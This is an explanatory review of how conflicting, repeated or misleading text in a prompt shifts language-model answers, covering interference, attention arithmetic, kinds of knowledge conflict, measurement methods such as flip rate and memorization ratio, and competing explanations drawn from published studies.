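# How conflicting text in the prompt changes a language model's answers

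## How a model answers from supplied text, and how that text can interfere

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on both trained knowledge and context. Trained knowledge consists of the facts the model learned in training, which are stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that define it. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge, or just memory. Context is everything the model reads before it answers, including the question, the developer's instructions, documents, earlier turns of a conversation, and the output of any tools. A model can name the capital of Poland from trained knowledge alone, but it needs context to report a particular patient's blood pressure.

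A model's answer can change when the context contains contradictions or repetition, or conflicts with what the model learned in training. This sometimes happens even when the evidence stays the same, and researchers disagree about why the answer changes.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, give the example of a patient's log with three blood-pressure readings: 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later, and 125 at discharge. If a model is asked for the latest reading, the answer is 125, which comes last in the log and takes no calculation to find. But the log also contains two other numbers with the same label, and either could fill the same place in the reply. Wang and Sun distinguish search difficulty, the trouble of finding an item in a large amount of text, from interference, the trouble of telling that item apart from similar ones. They take their terms from the psychology of memory.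 Proactive interference means that earlier values of an item disturb recall of its latest value. Retroactive interference means that later values disturb recall of an earlier one, as when the question is about the triage reading.

### Picking the evidence without a search step

Much of what models read comes from search systems. Usually, a system fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retriever compared each question with 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia and fetched the best five or ten. A second model then wrote the answer with those passages as extra input. This design was attractive because engineers could update the system by swapping the document index, with no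 retraining. The system could still use knowledge from training, however. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

Fetching passages leaves a further selection to make, since the model must still find the sentence that matters. Some systems do this explicitly: a separate step judges whether the retrieved text is relevant, and the system then either uses the text or falls back on trained knowledge. Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied the alternative, in which the model writes its answer straight away and any judgment of relevance happens inside it. The explicit step costs time, and a wrong verdict carries over into the answer. Shen and colleagues write the ideal behaviour of an implicit system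 as a rule with two cases, where $q$ is the question, $c$ the context, $a$ an answer and $a^*$ the correct one:

$$p_{\text{robust}}(a \mid q, c) = \begin{cases} \delta(a - a^*) & \text{if } a^* \in c \\ p(a \mid q) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An ideal model gives the correct answer with certainty if the context contains it, and otherwise answers as though the context were absent. The experiments tested how close training brings models to this ideal.

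Implicit retrieval means picking the needed item out of the context while producing the answer. A model that replies "125" has done this, whether the log arrived through RAG or a nurse pasted it in. Under the rule above, the model should give the correct answer because it is in the context, but the rule gives no way to distinguish it from 120 and 128, which are there too. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task, in-context retrieval, where the model must output the identifier of the relevant document, which makes its choice visible. In implicit retrieval, an observer usually sees only the final answer and has to infer which line produced it.

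### The attention formula, with invented numbers

A language model selects information from its context mainly through attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built around attention and is the design behind most current language models. To predict the next token, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. Each token already in the context has two lists, a key and a value. The model multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score for how well that token matches the query. It also divides each score by a constant to keep the scores in a sensible range. A function called softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Attention outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

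The share that falls on a given stretch of text is its attention mass. For a single piece of evidence with score $s^*$, among other tokens with scores $s_j$, it is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The top of the fraction depends on the evidence, but the bottom depends on everything in the context, so other text can shrink the evidence's share without changing the evidence itself.

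Suppose the discharge reading is a single token with weight $e^{s^*} = 100$, and the prompt also contains 1,000 neutral tokens, such as form headings, meal orders and an address, each with weight 0.01. The neutral tokens have a total weight of 10, so the discharge reading receives 100/110, or 0.91, of the attention. Adding five earlier blood-pressure readings that match the query almost as well, with weight 80 each, reduces its share to 100/510, or 0.20. The discharge reading still has the largest weight of any single token, but the five old readings together receive 0.78 of the attention, so the average that attention passes on consists mostly of outdated values. Neutral text alone could reduce the discharge reading's share to 0.20, but that would take 41,000 neutral tokens instead of 1,000 neutral tokens and five old readings.

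Published theory supports both halves of the example. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), one relevant token among N needs a score advantage of the order of log N to keep its share of attention. In the log without the old readings, ten times as much neutral text would cut the evidence's share from 0.91 to 0.50, and its score would have to rise by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to restore that share. According to *Make Each Token Count* (2026), the attention left for the useful tokens tends to zero as the number of tokens with similar scores grows. Under the formula, then, both added length and competing text can draw attention away from the evidence. Which has the larger effect depends on the scores a real model assigns, which can't be calculated from the formula alone.

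These numbers are made up, and real models are more complicated. Attention runs in many parallel units, called heads, stacked in layers. Even the small model that Gollapudi and colleagues trained, with 0.6 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 16 heads, which makes 448 separate sets of shares for each token it writes. One head may give most of its attention to the discharge reading while another gives most of its attention to old readings. Other components process the result between layers, and some models alter the softmax, for instance by adding a constant to the denominator. A share of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance of a correct answer. Gollapudi and colleagues measured attention mass as a collection of documents grew, and such measurements can help show whether errors come from length or from competing statements.

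### Kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts conflicts into three categories by where the conflicting information comes from, and most later work has kept these categories.

In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts what the model learned in training. Xu and colleagues give two causes, which call for opposite responses. The context is right if the world has changed since training, but the trained answer is right if the context contains misinformation. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) has an example of each. In training data from before the 2026 World Cup final, Argentina are the reigning champions, and a prompt reporting Spain's victory in that final corrects the error. The test prompt "The capital of Poland is London" has much the same form but is false. A model that always followed the context, or always ignored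 it, would therefore get one of the two wrong.

Inter-context conflict is a contradiction between two parts of the context. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) show a typical pair of web pages, one warning that vape pens may raise the risk of "popcorn lung" and the other saying that vaping does no harm. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) also includes in this category an AI agent whose stored memories contradict its written procedures, since both reach the model as text in the prompt.

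Intra-memory conflict is conflict within a model's trained knowledge. It shows up when the model gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. Xu and colleagues trace it to inconsistent training data, randomness in how models choose tokens, and later attempts to edit stored facts. It has been studied little, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier papers. It matters here mainly because it complicates experiments. If an answer changes when the question is reworded, the context may not be the cause.

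The categories overlap. If a model already has an answer about vaping, at least one of the two web pages disagrees with it, so the inter-context conflict is also a context-memory conflict. The patient log avoids this overlap because the model has no prior belief about this patient. Strictly speaking, the log doesn't contradict itself either. Blood pressure was 120 at triage and 125 at discharge, and both statements are true. They compete as answers only because the question calls for one value and the log has three.

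Most experiments build their conflicts artificially, so their failure rates measure how a model behaves once a conflict arises and give very little information about how often its users will meet one. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) compared such test sets with evidence retrieved for real fact-checking and concluded that the synthetic sets overstate the impact of knowledge conflicts, which are rare in retrieved data.

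### Distractors, rivals and presentation

A distractor is text in the context that does not help answer the question. The patient's meal order is one, and so is a heart rate of 88, although it looks more like the evidence. A rival gives a different value for the thing the question asks about, as the reading of 128 does. Researchers often use "distractor" for both, which makes results look more comparable than they are. Shen and colleagues use the word for passages that a search engine ranked highly but that lack the answer. Wang and Sun use it for rivals, namely earlier values of the same item, as do Fouilhé and colleagues, whose rival is the false capital.

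How the evidence is presented is similarly distinct from what it says. Presentation covers order, repetition, wording, layout and source labels. Conflict structure covers which statements disagree, how many are on each side, and whether the contradiction is explicit or must be inferred. Moving the discharge line to the top of the log changes its presentation, while adding a doctor's note that gives the discharge reading as 135 changes the conflict structure. Five copies of one nurse's entry count as presentation because they add no evidence, but entries from five nurses who each took the reading separately would count as five statements. A model given only the text may have no good way to distinguish these two cases.

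Position bias is a model's tendency to favour evidence because of where it appears in the prompt. The bias is called primacy if the model favours what comes first and recency if it favours what comes last.

### How researchers measure the effect

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the obvious measure. Han and colleagues asked six models 920 yes/no health questions. Mean accuracy was 82.4% with no document, 91.6% with a correct document and 42.5% with an incorrect one. But accuracy doesn't show where an error came from. A model that reports the latest blood pressure as 128 and one that reports 88 are equally wrong, but probably for different reasons.

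For context-memory conflicts, researchers therefore also count how many answers follow the context. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, scores each reply as following the document, keeping to the trained answer, or doing neither. A high share of replies that follow the document is good or bad depending on whether the document was right. A high share also does not always mean that the context overrode something the model had memorized. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one, but those models could not name a single author correctly even without a conflict.

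Flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when only the presentation changes. Han and colleagues measured it by showing each model the same two opposing documents in both orders and counting the changed answers. Flip rate detects changes that accuracy can miss, because flips from right to wrong can cancel flips from wrong to right. The accuracy of one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders, yet reversing the documents changed at least 11.4% of every model's answers. Definitions of flip rate vary, but *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images, counts a question as flipped if any one of several rewordings changes the answer, so a longer list of rewordings gives the question more chances to flip.

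Flip rates need a baseline too, because many models give different answers to an identical prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that reordering multiple-choice options changed a closed model's answer about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order. Without that comparison, the flip rate would have looked like sensitivity to order. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) recommends subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs and also reporting the uncorrected agreement. Without such a control, a flip rate is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of presentation.

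The finest measure is the shift in answer probability. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, define it for a possible answer $w$ as the log-probability with the context minus the log-probability without it:

$$\Delta = \log p(w \mid c, q) - \log p(w \mid q)$$

Putting "Paris is part of France" before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" raises the probability a model gives to "France". If that probability rose from, say, 0.01 to 0.05, its log would rise by about 1.6, but the model would still answer "Japan", so accuracy and flip rate would not change. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) calls this effect contextual entrainment, meaning that a word becomes more probable merely because it appeared in the context. This held even for a single random word, such as "Promotion" placed before a question about Greece. The change in log probability is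 a sensitive measure, but many of the shifts it detects never change the answer a user sees.

### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for these changes, which lead to different predictions about the patient log. On the weighing view, a model compares the document with its trained knowledge and answers from whichever is stronger, so the coherence of the document and the familiarity of the fact should matter a good deal, and shuffling or copying lines should matter little. On the surface-form view, wording and mere presence matter most, so five copies of the triage line should pull the answer towards 120, and even an unrelated number should gain some probability. On the competition view, similar entries compete for a limited retrieval capacity, so each further blood-pressure reading should make errors more likely even in a log of fixed length, while pages of neutral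 notes should do much less harm. On the training-and-task view, none of these effects has a fixed size, and practice on cluttered logs or an instruction about which source to trust should change the outcome even if the log stays the same. The predictions differ most clearly over length, order, repetition, the kind of conflict, and inputs other than documents.

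## The view that models weigh the document against what they know

On the weighing view, a change of answer can be perfectly reasonable, because the document may simply be stronger than what the model learned in training. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes that comparison exact. Let $m$ be the trained answer, $d$ the document's answer and $c$ the document itself:

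$$\log \frac{p(d \mid c)}{p(m \mid c)} = \log \frac{p(d)}{p(m)} + \log \frac{p(c \mid d)}{p(c \mid m)}$$

The first term on the right is how strongly the model favours one answer over the other before it reads the document. The second is how much more likely such a document would be if its answer were true than if the other answer were. A model that favours Warsaw over London as the capital of Poland by 99 to 1 should switch only if the document would be more than 99 times as likely if London were the capital. A detailed, consistent article might meet that threshold, but a garbled sentence would fall far short. The view predicts that coherence and familiarity matter, and both predictions are worth testing even if models don't literally do this calculation.

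### Swapped names and fluent passages

The early experiments seemed to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, and replaced each answer throughout the accompanying passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

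The model was T5, a text generator that Longpre and colleagues had trained further on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They kept only the questions it answered correctly from the original passage. After the swap, it rarely gave the new name more than half the time. Their summary measure, the memorization ratio, compares the share of answers that kept the original name, $p_o$, with the share that adopted the substitute, $p_s$:

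$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, restate one of these results as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, so the original made up 27% of the answers that matched either one. The remaining 36% matched neither. For example, one altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", and the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". Jeripity Venkata later wrote that models in this experiment ignored the document about 47% of the time, which looks like a mix-up of the two shares. Models kept the original answer less often than that, and were about twice as likely to give a third answer as to keep the original.

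The cases in which models kept their memorized answers fit the weighing view fairly well. The memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also occurred in the training data, compared with 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. For familiar answers, the ratio also rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The model kept the familiar original most often when the swap was absurd, at least 83% of the time when a person, place or organisation replaced a date or number. But the ratio for familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9% once Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data.

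Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the name swaps themselves were the problem, because the rest of the passage still points to the old name. In their example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Given this sentence, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

So Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write a fresh passage in support of each false answer. One passage says that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a government website, a royal palace and some museums as evidence. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Each model first gave its own answer and the background to it. The researchers then dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after rereading that background, which left only reasonably firm beliefs. For the remaining questions, the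 model chose between its own answer, the false one and "uncertain".

When the passages had swapped names, the models often gave the answers they had learned in training, especially the closed models (ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2), but they mostly followed fluent passages. When two fluent passages supported the false answer and no passage opposed it, the memorization ratio on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM 2. The five open models ranged from 1.7% to 4.6%. The ratios varied much more on yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, reaching 44.9% for one small model. The contrast between swapped and fluent passages is the best evidence for the coherence half of the weighing view. Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models, so differences between a 2021 model and a 2023 one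 can't explain it.

This comparison doesn't isolate coherence, because the written passages also supply supporting details that a swapped sentence lacks. A further test suggests that those details matter a lot. When the prompt contained one passage for each answer, ChatGPT chose the false answer 56.7% of the time. That fell to 18.8% when the false answer appeared without its passage. Removing the passage for the answer ChatGPT had learned in training made almost no difference, with ChatGPT choosing that answer 43.9% of the time instead of 42.7%. The weighing view predicts this asymmetry, since a claim that contradicts what the model learned should need more support than one that agrees with it.

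Xie and colleagues use the term confirmation bias for a model's preference for evidence that agrees with its trained answer. GPT-4's ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side, and reached 80% on questions about the most popular subjects. The case is weaker for ChatGPT, whose ratio with one passage on each side was 43.0%. A ratio below half is hard to describe as a bias towards the trained answer. Any model that reads both passages will also give its own answer more often when one of them supports it.

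Some of their other results fit the view poorly. Just changing which passage came first moved PaLM 2's ratio from 38.6% to 72.2%. Irrelevant text also had a surprisingly large effect, though it gives a model no reason to change its answer. When the only passage was about something else, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time and its own answer 6.3% of the time, on questions where its own answer had passed the firmness checks.

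### From one passage to a hundred

Chen and colleagues tested whether models would still give memorized answers that contradict the text in a more realistic system that reads many passages at once. Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, processes each passage separately and combines them all to write the answer. They replaced the answer in every passage with a random name of the same type. On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1% for a reader trained and run on one passage and 3.6% for a reader trained and run on a hundred.

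Jeripity Venkata's interpretation is that a hundred agreeing documents overwhelm the model's memory, but another result from the same experiment suggests a different explanation. When Chen and colleagues gave the hundred-passage reader a single passage at test time, its ratio was even lower, at 1.5%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the ratio was 34.8% for the one-passage reader, 8.5% for the hundred-passage reader given a hundred passages, and 13.3% for the same reader given one. Reading more passages may therefore lower the ratio a little on TriviaQA, but most of the drop again came from training. Chen and colleagues favour an explanation based on the quality of retrieval during training. The retrieved text contained the right answer for 48.5% of questions with one passage and 88.7% with a hundred, so the hundred-passage reader learned that documents are usually worth trusting. One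 could call that weighing too, but it involves no judgment of the particular document being read.

Trained knowledge influenced the answers again when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer. The reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% on Natural Questions, and 59% against 15% on TriviaQA. They conclude that models use trained knowledge to break ties. The two answers weren't quite evenly matched, because the substitutes were random names in passages written around the original, the same flaw that Xie and colleagues later pointed to. The preference for the original weakened when Chen and colleagues used more realistic alternatives, such as answers from an outdated version of the source text.

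A system that weighs evidence should also become less confident when the evidence conflicts. With half the passages altered, the reader's probability for the correct answer fell for 70% of TriviaQA questions. It fell for only half of the questions in Natural Questions, as would be expected if the conflict had no effect.

What the sentences asserted also had little effect on the reader's answers. In one test, Chen and colleagues edited a statement that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, won their division in 1995 to say that they did not. Even when every sentence containing the answer was edited this way, the reader with a hundred passages still gave that answer 71% of the time. Memory may partly explain this, since the reader had learned the same answer in training. Larger models seem to handle negation better. Fouilhé and colleagues compared "The capital of Poland is London" with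 "The capital of Poland is not London" across the Pythia family of open models. Adding "not" cut the share of answers naming the false capital by 42 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter model but had little effect in the smallest.

### Measuring the model's certainty

In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Kevin Du and colleagues measured how far a given context shifts a model's answers and how easily answers about a given subject shift. In controlled tests like these, assertive wording made models follow the context more. Jeripity Venkata reads later work as showing that the assertiveness of web documents was almost unrelated to how much models used them. Augenstein, whose group did that later work, still suspects that direct and assertive language partly explains why models rely heavily on articles from fact-checkers.

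Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, altered facts in documents to create errors ranging from subtle to blatant. As the weighing view predicts, models followed a document less often as its claim moved further from the truth, and more often when they had given their own first answer a low probability.

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tried to reconcile the whole literature in May 2026 by arguing that earlier studies had compared different situations, or regimes. In the first regime, the model sees only a contradicting document, and the quality of the document decides. In the second, the model's trained answer is explicitly in play as well, and the model's certainty decides. (A third covers prompts that tell the model which source to trust.)

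The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, Jeripity Venkata picked a false answer of the right kind and wrote it as a flat statement, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one condition, this statement came before the question. In another, the model first answered the question unaided, then the next message contradicted its answer and repeated the question. The table gives the percentage of replies that adopted the false answer.

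| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Same, least-viewed subjects | Same, most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

The models nearly always gave the answer stated in a single false sentence. They did so less often after they had already committed to an answer, and for four of the five models the drop was much larger on well-known subjects. DeepSeek's low figure should be interpreted with some care, because a quarter of its replies supported neither answer.

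To test the effect of familiarity more finely, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes/no outcome. If $p$ is the probability that a model adopts the false answer and $v$ is the number of page views, the fitted equation has the form

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log(v + 1)$$

This resembles the Bayesian formula, with page views standing in for the model's prior leaning. The estimates of $\beta$ ran from −0.38 to −0.50, so each increase of one unit on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 2.7 times the views, cut the odds of adopting the false answer by 31% to 40%. Claude's $\beta$ was −0.39, so ten times the views would multiply its odds by about 0.41. If Claude adopted the false answer on 95% of questions at one level of popularity, it would do so on about 89% at ten times that level. The effect was gradual but statistically significant for all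 five models, though Gemini's was no longer significant when the analysis counted replies that took neither side as a separate outcome.

Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence, since every false claim was one short assertive sentence, so the central claim about the first regime still rests on Longpre and Xie. It is also unclear how often the false sentence contradicted something the model knew. Without a document, the models answered only between 39.6% (DeepSeek) and 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, and on the rest the false sentence contradicted an answer that was already wrong. In a version of the test where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

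The effect of commitment also has a confound. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when a single message reminded it of its answer, and 84.0% of the time when the answer was in an earlier turn. The two versions also differed in wording, although Jeripity Venkata concludes that only the structure of the conversation had changed. The second message of the two-turn version opened with "New source disagrees", which the single-message version lacked. This notice of disagreement might make a model more careful whether or not it has already committed to an answer.

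Some of the false answers were implausible. One was an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, given as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another was a director who died in 1954, given as the director of *Breaking Bad*. A model may reject these because the dates are impossible, even if it has no firm memory of the right answer. To check whether this explained the familiarity effect in Llama, Jeripity Venkata dropped all 60 questions on which it had resisted the lone sentence. The effect shrank to about half its size but remained significant. The paper has a single author and at least one error that matters to readers. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%, which is the results table's figure for obscure ones.

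### Do the two effects hold up elsewhere?

Fouilhé and colleagues found the coherence effect in all 31 open models they tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters. Replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of answers that followed the context by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

Familiarity predicted the answers less well. Models gave the trained capital clearly more often for frequently mentioned countries in 17 of the 31 cases, and the relationship disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model with far more training data may store even rare facts firmly, so frequency would no longer matter. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The researchers also had to estimate frequency from general word counts, which may not match the models' training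 data.

Results from Augenstein's group are harder for this view to explain. Their test set, DynamicQA, separates facts that never change from facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. False contexts overrode the unchanging facts *more* easily than the changeable ones, although the view predicts that unchanging facts should be the hardest to override, since everything the model read in training agreed on them. Changeability also predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested a related measure, the number of edits to a subject's entry in the database Wikidata, and found that it had no predictive value after accounting for page views. The difference may come from the questions, because most PopQA questions are about settled matters, such as who directed a film. The kind of resistance that Longpre and colleagues measured is probably also rarer outside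 artificial tests, as Augenstein notes.

Fouilhé and colleagues also included a control that casts doubt on whether fluent passages work because they are coherent. Between a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and the question, they placed 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this filler raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families it often lowered the share, by as much as 38.8 points. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why coherent passages worked in all 31 models, but coherence probably explains little of their effect in Pythia.

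The wording of the question mattered even more. When the prompt ended in a standard question-and-answer format, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the trained capital 0.0% of the time. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the equivalent for another country), it did so 95.0% of the time. The false statement and the model's knowledge were the same in both cases. A defender of the weighing view could reply that "of course" signals a request for the commonly accepted answer, but then the result also depends on how the model interprets the task, not only on the evidence and the model's certainty.

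More recent models still accept plausible falsehoods from a document, even on questions they can usually answer correctly. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. It used exam-style questions in health, psychology and economics, keeping the 86 that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then expanded the most believable wrong option for each question into a document. Across the five models, most responses chose the document's answer, though the GPT and Claude models did so least often. The models rejected the document's answer most often on FaithEval, an older test set whose claims are openly counterfactual.

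Luo and colleagues also gave the models writing tasks based on the false documents, such as drafting an official leaflet, and had the models rate how plausible each document was. As plausibility rose, the share of responses that flagged the false claim fell from nearly all to about a quarter. This is strong evidence for the weighing view, but it doesn't separate the effect of the document's plausibility from the effect of the model's own knowledge. The ratings came from the models being tested rather than from experts in the subject, and a false claim tends to look plausible to a model that knows little about the subject.

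### Heads that favour the context and heads that favour memory

If a model does set two sources against each other, some part of it has to carry each side. Attention heads are the obvious candidates. Take the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". One head might attend to "London" and copy it forward, which raises London's score as the next word. Another might attend to "Poland" and draw out the link to Warsaw that training left in the weights. Every component of the network adds its output to a running total, and the model computes the scores of all possible next tokens from that total. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and treating each city as a single token, the contest comes down to a sum:

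$$\log \frac{p(\text{London})}{p(\text{Warsaw})} \approx \sum_k g_k$$

$g_k$ is what component $k$ adds to London's score minus what it adds to Warsaw's. Suppose a context head contributes +3, a memory head contributes −2, and the other contributions cancel. The sum is 1, which favors London over Warsaw by 73% to 27%. Doubling the memory head's output changes the sum to −1 and reverses the percentages.

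*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) reported heads of both kinds in the GPT-2 and Pythia families. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) named them memory heads and context heads. As Jeripity Venkata notes, the names describe a head's main function, and a memory head may have other functions too. Fouilhé and colleagues studied when the two answers compete, using the logit lens, which converts the running total after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. In every family they tested, the scores for the two capitals separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This is consistent with a late competition between two candidates, but it doesn't show which components determine the outcome.

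However, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the heads don't keep to their roles. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' account of that work, a context head can become a memory head, or the reverse, when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effect of adjusting several heads together isn't the sum of their separate effects.

The formula helps to show why. The sum holds for any one prompt, but each $g_k$ depends on that head's input, which includes the output of every earlier layer. Changing the prompt a little, or turning one head up, changes the later terms as well. A list of context heads based on prompts about capital cities may therefore fail on a longer passage about the same cities. The behavioural claim could still be true, because a model could balance two sources without having a fixed part for each. But it lacks the most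 direct kind of support, which would be a component that researchers could turn up or down with predictable results.

### Knowing the cue and keeping the usual meaning

Trained knowledge also includes the ordinary meanings of phrases, and these can override a document even when the model has clearly registered what it says. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 25 familiar English expressions with two opening scenes. For "spill the beans", one scene describes a warehouse that stores sacks of kidney beans and lentils, and the other describes a team guarding secret plans for a product launch. The prompt begins with one of these scenes, continues with up to 128,000 tokens of neutral filler, and ends with the sentence "During the closing shift, Riley spilled the beans". The model then chooses between a literal and a figurative reading. Separate prompts ask the model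 to identify the opening scene, and to interpret the sentence without a scene, which shows its default reading.

He and colleagues looked at the cases where the default was wrong. The eight models they tested identified the scene in 98.9% to 100% of these cases, but chose the right reading in only 80.6% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score. When asked both questions in a single prompt, it identified every scene correctly but still misread the phrase in 8% to 10% of cases, so asking the questions separately doesn't fully explain the gap. Distance also had little effect, as the model's accuracy on the readings was 89.1% overall and 88.0% with the longest filler.

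In most of the errors, the model chose the idiomatic meaning. "Cold feet" produced 19 errors across the eight models, and in all 19 the model chose the figurative reading although it had correctly identified the literal scene when asked. On the weighing view, a strong prior for the idiom outweighed the evidence in the text. But a warehouse full of beans should settle the meaning for any reader who takes it into account, so if the models are weighing the two, they give the text too little weight.

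Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1 made no errors on the English phrases. They were the only models run on their providers' default settings. For the other five, He and colleagues switched off extended thinking, the step-by-step reasoning that some models do before they answer. The researchers leave open for later work whether such reasoning closes the gap.

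## The view that wording and mere presence in the prompt drive answers

Supporters of the surface-form view hold that wording and mere presence in the prompt matter most, though content can still have some effect. They predict that answers will change a lot when only the form changes and only a little when only the evidence changes.

### Relevance and the appearance of rigour

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave an early version of this view in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They paired contentious yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web passages arguing each side. They gave a model one passage from each side and told it to answer yes or no using only that text. A passage's win rate was the share of trials in which the model's answer agreed with it, with each passage tested against at least five opposing passages in both orders. They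 tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

For every model except GPT-4, passages more similar to the question won clearly more often, while readability and range of vocabulary made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect or lowered the win rate, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" But adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence for either answer.

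A reader with only two passages has some reason to prefer the one that addresses the question directly. *MillStone* (2025) also objects that the prompts weren't neutral and may have biased the answers. It cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which statistics and quotations raised a page's rank in AI-powered search, so signs of reliability can matter in some settings.

In newer models they matter a good deal, whether or not they are genuine. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on invented workplace chats in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In the most revealing chats, one source disagreed with the other three. An index measured how far the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ moved from the average of the others, $c$, towards the dissenter's figure, $a$:

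$$\text{index} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

An index of 0 means the model sided with the majority, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure. In one chat, the majority put customer retention at about 82%. A dissenting analyst put it at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossible for a sample of 2,400 customers, which would give one about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated retention at 52–55%, an index of 0.8 to 0.9.

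Dissenters had almost no influence when they made a bare claim, but a lot when they described a plausible method. Adding impossible statistics to that description increased their influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Yet all six models identified the flaw in the analyst's claim at least 95% of the time when they reviewed it on its own. No model identified a subtler flaw in a marketing example more than 23% of the time, so some of the failures in the chats may reflect a lack of statistical skill.

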